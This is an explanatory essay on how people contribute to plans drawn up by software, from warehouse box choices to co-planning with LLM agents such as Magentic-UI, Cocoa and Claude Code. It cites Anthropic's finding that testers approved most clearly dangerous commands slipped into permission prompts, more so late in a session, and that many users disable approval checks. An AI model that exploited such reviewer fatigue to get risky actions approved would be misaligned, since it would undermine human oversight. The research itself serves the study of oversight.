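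The rate also combines changes that workers had to make with changes they chose to make. Workers in the experiment switched boxes for 295 of every 1,000 packages, and some of those packages may have held items that would not fit in the prescribed box. The table combines the experiment's rate with invented numbers of packages whose items would not fit.

| Packages that could not fit | Packages with a real choice | Switches by choice | Rate among packages with a choice |
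|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 295 | 29.5% |
| 100 | 900 | 195 | 21.7% |
| 250 | 750 | 45 | 6.0% |

The recorded override rate is 29.5% in all three cases. In the third case, workers nearly always followed the program when they could. Even deliberately switching to a larger box is closer to editing a plan than to creating one.

Delivery workers are also sometimes forced to change a planned route. One food courier interviewed for *A Mixed-Methods Analysis of the Algorithm-Mediated Labor of Online Food Deliverers* (2022) complained that the route software considered only distance, so it sent couriers across a railway line, which in practice required a long detour.

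The opposite error, in which a deliberate change looks forced, also occurs. *Don't Fake It If You Can't Make It* (2026), by Arora, Choudhary and Kireyev, examines drivers who mark a delivery as failed without attempting it. The data cover 3.4 million parcels from 71 delivery centres and more than 135 million location records from the drivers' phones. A false report looks the same in the delivery log as a customer who was out, but the location records can help to separate them by showing whether the driver went to the address. According to Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul, drivers were more likely to file false reports when they expected no complaint and a good chance of delivering the next day. These drivers overrode the plan on purpose, but to avoid work rather than to improve the plan.

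Workers can also change the records that software relies on, as some factory schedulers do with due dates. In July 2026, Business Insider reported on software that Amazon was testing to assign warehouse workers to stations. IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), a Chinese summary of that report, describes internal documents in which Amazon acknowledged that some warehouses "hid" hours by editing time records. Managers also ignored recommendations and pressed engineers to switch the automation off. A count of rejected recommendations would include the ignored ones but miss the edited records and the pressure on engineers.

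The managers had reasons to override the software. HuffPost's *'Apágalo ahora y te lo explico'*, a Spanish account, reports that it recommended removing staff after brief dips in the number of packages and did not account for differences in what individual workers could do. Amazon replied that the test involved a small number of US warehouses, the problems were neither widespread nor persistent, and managers still made the final decisions. None of these accounts gives an override rate.

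An override rate would miss any change that a manager considered and dropped, such as moving two people to another area. Companies can also raise acceptance by removing choices. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul suggest testing a system that shows couriers only the best two or three next stops. A courier picking at random from three would match the optimum 33% of the time, more often than the Shanghai couriers did with 14 or more stops left.

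Amazon's documents set out a plan to enforce the software's decisions, partly on the grounds that the company could not otherwise measure the algorithm's accuracy. Accuracy is hard to measure because when a manager overrides a recommendation, nobody sees what would have happened without the change. But Amazon could enforce recommendations only on randomly chosen shifts and compare the results with shifts on which managers were free to override them, much as the Zalando researchers blocked only some price changes.

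## Editing and originating plans with language models

Packers and delivery drivers usually depart from a plan while they are carrying it out. Newer programs, agents that run on large language models, show people the plan beforehand and let them change it. The agents take a request in ordinary words, draft a list of steps, and then carry them out by opening web pages, running code or editing files. When a person and an agent settle the list together before the agent acts, researchers call it co-planning.

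### From a request to an accepted plan

Suppose the baker types, "Find us cheaper flour." The agent may first ask a clarifying question, such as how many sacks the bakery uses in a week, and use the answer to draft the plan. The agent then lists three steps: search for local wholesalers, compare their prices per sack, and order ten sacks from the cheapest. The baker changes the list before accepting it.

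| Step in the accepted plan | Who does it | What the baker changed | Kind of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find out which allergens the hospital must avoid | Baker | Added the step and put it first | Origination |
| Search for local wholesalers | Agent | Nothing | Ratification |
| Compare prices per sack, including delivery | Agent | Added "including delivery" | Edit |
| Order ten sacks from the cheapest | Baker | Took the step over from the agent | Edit |

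The baker was the first to propose one of the plan's four steps, or 25%. The agent starts work once the baker accepts the plan. If the cheapest wholesaler turns out to deliver only on Tuesdays, the plan may have to change again. The agent can propose a revision, or the baker can interrupt and rewrite the remaining steps.

In *Magentic-UI*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) suggest four possible benefits of settling the plan before the agent starts work. It can expose a misunderstanding before the agent spends minutes or hours on the wrong task. People can add what they already know. For example, an agent asked to buy a charger for a Surface laptop might plan to look on Amazon, although the user knows that only Microsoft's site officially sells it. In some fields, the person may also plan better than the agent. Someone who has read the plan can also watch the agent less closely.

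### Three designs for sharing a plan

Magentic-UI is an open-source research prototype from Microsoft. A lead program, the Orchestrator, divides the work among agents that browse the web, write code or handle files. Each step of its plan has a title, details and the name of the agent responsible. The user can edit the text, type a comment or request a new draft, and work begins only after the user accepts the plan. If the agents get stuck, the Orchestrator drafts a new plan, which the user must also accept.

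The Orchestrator can also assign a step to the user, such as solving a CAPTCHA. It is instructed to try the other agents first, so the design keeps requests for human help to a minimum.

Mozannar and colleagues had Magentic-UI write its plans in plain sentences because users can easily read and change them. Plans written as code would be more flexible but harder to understand. Another drawback of plain sentences is that Magentic-UI relies on a language model to interpret an edit, whereas MAPGEN could calculate whether an operator's change to a rover's schedule was possible.

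After a task, Magentic-UI can turn the record of what happened, including the user's messages, into a saved plan for similar tasks. A correction the user typed the first time can then appear in a plan the program proposes, which makes it hard to tell who contributed that step. ForMAT's library of military plans had a similar problem.

Cocoa, which Feng, Pu and colleagues (2024) built for scientists, puts the plan inside the researcher's project notes. The researcher highlights a question, the program offers several plans, and the researcher picks one. Each step has a switch that assigns it to the agent or the researcher. For example, a researcher might let the agent run a broad search but choose the few papers it starts from.

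Cocoa can run the whole plan, pausing at steps assigned to the user, or run one step at a time. The user can correct the output of any step, for example by adding a paper the search missed, and can edit the remaining steps at any point. If a change makes later steps pointless, Cocoa replaces them. In Magentic-UI, by contrast, planning is a separate stage that ends when the user approves the plan.

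Many coding agents, which write and change software, now have a plan mode. Snowflake's *Agent mode and Plan mode*, the documentation for one such agent, explains that in plan mode the agent can read the code and ask clarifying questions but cannot modify files. The agent produces a plan for the user to review and approve. In its usual mode, it starts making changes immediately.

An example plan in a course from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists the files that will change, the order of work, the risks, and the tests that will prove the work is finished. Claude cannot edit files until an engineer accepts the plan, and a log records each revision and who accepted it.

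### What researchers changed in Cocoa's plans

Feng and colleagues tested Cocoa with 16 doctoral and postdoctoral researchers between October and December 2024. Each participant worked on two open questions from their own project, one with Cocoa and one with a chat program. Both systems ran the same agent on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

| What participants did to Cocoa's plans | Steps | Relative to the 86 steps completed |
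|---|---|---|
| Edited a step | 28 | 32.6% |
| Reassigned a step | 15 | 17.4% |
| Added a step | 12 | 14.0% |
| Deleted a step | 4 | 4.7% |

The published table gives 36.5% for edits, but 28 of 86 is 32.6%, the figure in the paper's text.

The counts of added and edited steps are the closest the Cocoa study comes to measuring origination. If participants completed all 12 steps they added, they were the first to propose at least 12 of the 86 steps, or 14%. The share could be as high as 40 steps, or 47%, if every edit replaced a step with the participant's own idea and nobody edited a step they had added. The counts don't show whether an edit corrected one word or changed the whole purpose of a step.

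On 14 occasions, Cocoa also rewrote later steps because a participant had changed an earlier one.

On a scale of 1 to 5, participants gave Cocoa a median rating of 4 for how easily they could steer it, significantly higher than the chat program's 3. Both systems had a median usefulness rating of 3.5, and their ratings for ease of use did not differ significantly. These ratings came from the participants, so they don't show that Cocoa led to better research. The chat program had no editable plan, but the experiment compared two whole systems, so it cannot isolate the effect of editing.

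Participants spent about a fifth of their time planning, whether they used Cocoa or the chat program. In Cocoa they spent 15.2% of the session working on the results of steps, compared with 3.1% on the nearest equivalent in the chat program. They also spent less time just reading output, 33.6% compared with 54.1%. Relative to the chat program, Cocoa seems to have increased people's involvement in carrying out the plan more than in drawing it up.

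### Steps that people keep for themselves

Before building Cocoa, Feng and colleagues interviewed nine doctoral students, who said they wanted to do the high-level reasoning and synthesis themselves. But in the lab study, most participants assigned every step to the agent, even steps that Cocoa had assigned to the participants. Some were curious to see what the agent could do, and one said there wasn't enough time to do any steps personally.

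Seven of the 16 participants then used Cocoa for a week on their own projects. They assigned more steps to themselves than they had in the lab, including close reading, running experiments and working out the main idea of a project. One participant often kept the last step, which concerned what was new in the project, because they trusted the agent least there.

The week-long study is small, and its participants volunteered to continue, so they may have liked Cocoa more than the others did. Still, it suggests that a 90-minute test can underestimate how much of a plan people want to keep. It also makes the nine students' stated preferences more believable, since people acted on similar preferences once they had time.

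### Edits that repaired one plan and damaged others

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) ran a much larger experiment to test whether people can catch an agent's mistakes. Earlier research had found that language models could rarely produce workable plans alone but could help a reliable planning program search for one. The researchers thought people might take that program's place.

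The 248 participants, recruited online, supervised an agent on six simulated everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency and setting an alarm. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023. One group of participants could edit the agent's plans, a second could correct its actions during execution, a third could do both, and a fourth could do neither.

Of the 121 people who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one. They used the delete button 394 times, the add button 183 times, and a button that splits one step into two 126 times. Each person had six plans, so that is about one button use per plan and one added step for every four plans. Participants could also retype the text of a step, which these counts leave out. The figures don't give the share of plans edited, because someone who changed one plan counts the same as someone who changed all six.

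He and colleagues rated every plan from 1 to 5. The last two columns compare the groups in which the agent acted without supervision.

| Task | Program's plan | Edited plans, by group | Correct results without editing | Correct results with editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2.0 | 2.3, 2.4 | 0% | 10% |
| Pay a credit card | 3.0 | 2.9, 2.9 | 78% | 66% |
| Book a repair | 3.0 | 2.7, 2.9 | 44% | 36% |
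| Set an alarm | 5.0 | 4.3, 4.8 | 95% | 75% |
| Book a flight | 5.0 | 4.6, 4.8 | 98% | 92% |
| Plan a trip | 5.0 | 4.7, 4.6 | 6% | 3% |

Editing helped with the currency task. The program had put two transactions in one step, but the agent took only one action per step, so the second transaction never happened. Splitting the step would have fixed this, and the training had covered the one-action rule. Even so, only 10% to 13% of the people who could edit got the right result.

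On the other five tasks, average plan quality fell after editing, and the fall was significant for the repair, alarm, flight and trip plans. He and colleagues also compared how often everyone who could edit and everyone who couldn't got correct results. The difference was significant on only two tasks. Editing improved results on the currency task and worsened them on the alarm task.

The ratings are somewhat unfair to the editors. Three of the plans already had the top score of 5, so editing could not raise their scores. The researchers also graded plans against a fixed list of correct actions, which gives no credit for participants' own preferences. Participants had no real need for the alarm they were setting. However, He and colleagues excluded four participants who had produced more than three low-quality plans, which makes the remaining results look slightly better.

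The two groups that could edit used the same tools but averaged 4.3 and 4.8 on the alarm plan. Chance may explain part of the gap. The group that averaged 4.8 also checked the agent's actions as it worked, so its members may have learned from earlier tasks how the agent interpreted a step.

Most people did not notice flaws in the plans. Among those who could not edit, 90% of one group and 97% of the other trusted the imperfect plan for the repair booking. Being able to edit did not make people better at telling good plans from bad ones, but it made the work more mentally demanding and frustrating and lowered their confidence in the plans. One participant said they had "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

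Correcting the agent's actions was more useful in one case, the trip, where the program's plan was correct but the agent often picked an itinerary that did not match the request. Unsupervised agents got the right result 3% to 6% of the time, and supervised agents 22% to 23%. A person can check an itinerary against a request more easily than predict from a written step which itinerary the agent will pick. Across all six tasks, the group that could edit plans and correct actions got 56% right and the group that could do neither got 54%, which is not a significant difference.

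About a third of the tasks with a top-rated plan still failed, nearly always because the agent entered a wrong detail or produced no valid action. For the trip and similar tasks, no edit to the plan could have prevented the failure.

### Preferences, and a simulated person with the answer

Participants in He and colleagues' experiment carried out someone else's instructions, while the 12 people who tried Magentic-UI for an hour had a little more freedom. They ran three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes, and calculating whether annual aquarium passes would save a family money. Mozannar and colleagues report that participants often edited the plan before accepting it, usually to add personal preferences. They identify seven who did so but do not count the edits or the steps people added.

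Some of the edits may have had no effect. Three participants were disappointed that the agent had not incorporated their changes to the plan, although four others found that it followed plans faithfully. Ten of the 12 also tried to change the plan while the agent was working, with mixed success. Measuring people's contributions only by what they typed would therefore include changes that the agent ignored.

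Mozannar and colleagues also tested the value of human help by replacing the person with a language model. In April and May 2025, they tested Magentic-UI, running on GPT-4o, on 162 questions from GAIA, a set of problems that require web searches and several steps of reasoning.

| Who helped Magentic-UI | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 30.3% |
| A stronger model, o4-mini | 42.6% |
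| GPT-4o with a human-written plan for each question | 51.9% |

The version with the human-written plan shows how much a knowledgeable partner might add. Magentic-UI asked this partner for help during the work on only 10% of the questions. However, the partner also commented on every draft plan and supplied the final answer on 18% of the questions, when Magentic-UI had none. Up to 18 of the 21.6 percentage points gained could therefore have come from the partner's own answers rather than from better plans.

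Mozannar and colleagues call the results a lower bound on the value of human feedback, because real users can step in at any time. That is true of users who know how to solve the problem. But real users don't normally have a written solution, and the people in He and colleagues' experiment often made plans worse, so ordinary users could gain less.

### Interfaces meant to draw more from people

Several features of these programs could raise the amount that people contribute, but the studies tested them only as part of a whole system.

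Five of the 12 Magentic-UI participants wanted more clarifying questions when a task was vague. One suggested that an agent looking for restaurants should ask about the budget and whether the user is vegan. Two preferred to answer several questions at once rather than be interrupted repeatedly. People guide the program by answering, but it chooses the questions, so they may never mention something important that it did not ask about.

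Cocoa gives people several draft plans to choose from before they edit. Feng and colleagues did not compare this with a version that offered a single draft, so their study cannot show whether seeing alternatives leads people to add more of their own ideas or just to pick a draft.

Magentic-UI also lets users write a plan from scratch and run it, in which case the whole plan would be the person's. Mozannar and colleagues did not cover saved plans in their user study because the study was too short. A test of writing plans from scratch could have some people outline the steps before seeing the agent's draft, which the flight-planning experiments never did with routes.

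He and colleagues suggest showing people the consequences of a plan before they edit it. The agent could list the action it would take for each step, or simulate the whole plan first. This would amount to a what-if query. In the currency task, a user would have seen that the instructions called for two transactions but the list of actions had only one.

An editable plan can help only people who read it, and some users of the writing assistant described alongside the flight-planning experiments read the plans only occasionally.

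### Approving a plan and approving a command

GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o are old models, and results from them may not apply to current agents. A newer model might not put two transactions in one step, in which case editing would no longer help with the one task it improved in He and colleagues' experiment, while people could still spoil good plans. But newer agents also take on longer jobs, which give people more chances to add something the agent doesn't know.

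Records from coding agents cover more recent models, though most published figures come from the companies that sell the agents. Anthropic has released several sets of figures on its coding agent, Claude Code. They describe two kinds of approval. A user can approve a plan, which covers the whole approach to a job, or a permission prompt, which covers a single action. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code in its manual mode asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network.

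Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval but only 3% of permission prompts. Both are management by consent, the fifth level on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, so a designer could not have predicted the difference from the level of automation alone.

The gap may not mean that people check plans more carefully. Most commands are probably routine, and a sound plan can still be the wrong one for what the user wants. People who review plans may also care more about the details than those who let the agent start immediately. Anthropic published the figures to justify replacing most permission prompts with automatic checks, so it had a reason to stress how rarely people reject single actions. Its announcement doesn't identify the Claude models that produced the plans.

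The 39% rejection rate is also measured per plan presented, and one job can involve several plans. Suppose 100 users each ask for a plan and reject drafts until they like one, with a 39% chance of rejection each time. They would see about 164 drafts and reject about 64, but all 100 jobs would end with an accepted plan. The rate also doesn't show whether users explained what was wrong, dictated new steps or just asked for another attempt.

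Anthropic has tested how well people screen single actions before approving them. In a coding study with 1,053 hired professional testers, it replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of these commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. But the decline during a session is hard to explain except by fatigue or habit. The best comparison for plans is He and colleagues' currency task, in which about one person in eight or ten repaired the flaw. The two rates are similar, but a dangerous command is obvious to anyone who reads it carefully, whereas people could spot the currency flaw only if they remembered how the agent handled steps.

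### How experience changes supervision

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how supervision changes with experience, using data from millions of interactions with the company's agents. According to The Decoder's report on the study, new Claude Code users let the agent carry out all its actions without asking in about 20% of sessions. Experienced users did this more often, but they did not intervene much more often.

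Many users also choose to receive fewer approval prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

These figures all concern single actions, so they don't show whether experienced users also accept whole plans more readily. A user who has agreed on a careful plan has less reason to approve each later command individually, and so could contribute more to the planning while approving fewer actions.

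### Who decides what to do, and who decides how

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) comes closest to measuring how people and models divide planning in real use. The company analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026, across more than one family of Claude models. A language model read each session, listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each to the user or Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

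Anthropic defines planning as deciding what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished. Deciding which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run is execution. A plan produced in plan mode can include execution decisions, as the sample plan in Anthropic's course does by listing the files that will change. The 70% figure therefore does not mean that people wrote 70% of the plans.

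A user's share of the planning decisions can differ widely from their share of the steps originated. In an invented session, a user asks Claude to add a page where customers can track their orders, forbids any change to the payment code, and wants the work to continue until all the tests pass. Claude decides to build the page around the existing customer accounts, so the user has made three of the four planning decisions, or 75%. Claude then drafts ten steps and the user accepts them, so the user has guided the plan but originated none of its steps.

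Anthropic also had Claude rate how much expertise each user showed in the task, on a five-point scale from novice to expert. Claude took about five actions in response to a typical novice prompt and about 12 in response to a typical expert prompt. Sessions ended in success with firm evidence, such as passing tests, 15% of the time for novices and 28% to 33% of the time for users rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without any code written in 19% of cases, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

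The comparisons control for the kind of work, its estimated value and the user's occupation, among other things. But the expertise ratings and the success ratings come from the same transcripts. One sign of expertise was whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user. A session that went well for other reasons might make its user look more expert, so the link between expertise and success may be weaker than it seems.

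If the link is real, a person who types little may still contribute a lot, because a precise instruction from an expert leads to more than twice as many actions as a vague one from a novice.

Neither the rejection rate nor the share of decisions measures how much of a plan people originated. To measure that, a researcher would need the first draft of each plan, the accepted version and the messages in between. The log of revisions described in Anthropic's course would supply the drafts. The messages are needed because an engineer who rejects a draft may dictate a missing step, which then appears in the next draft as if Claude had proposed it.
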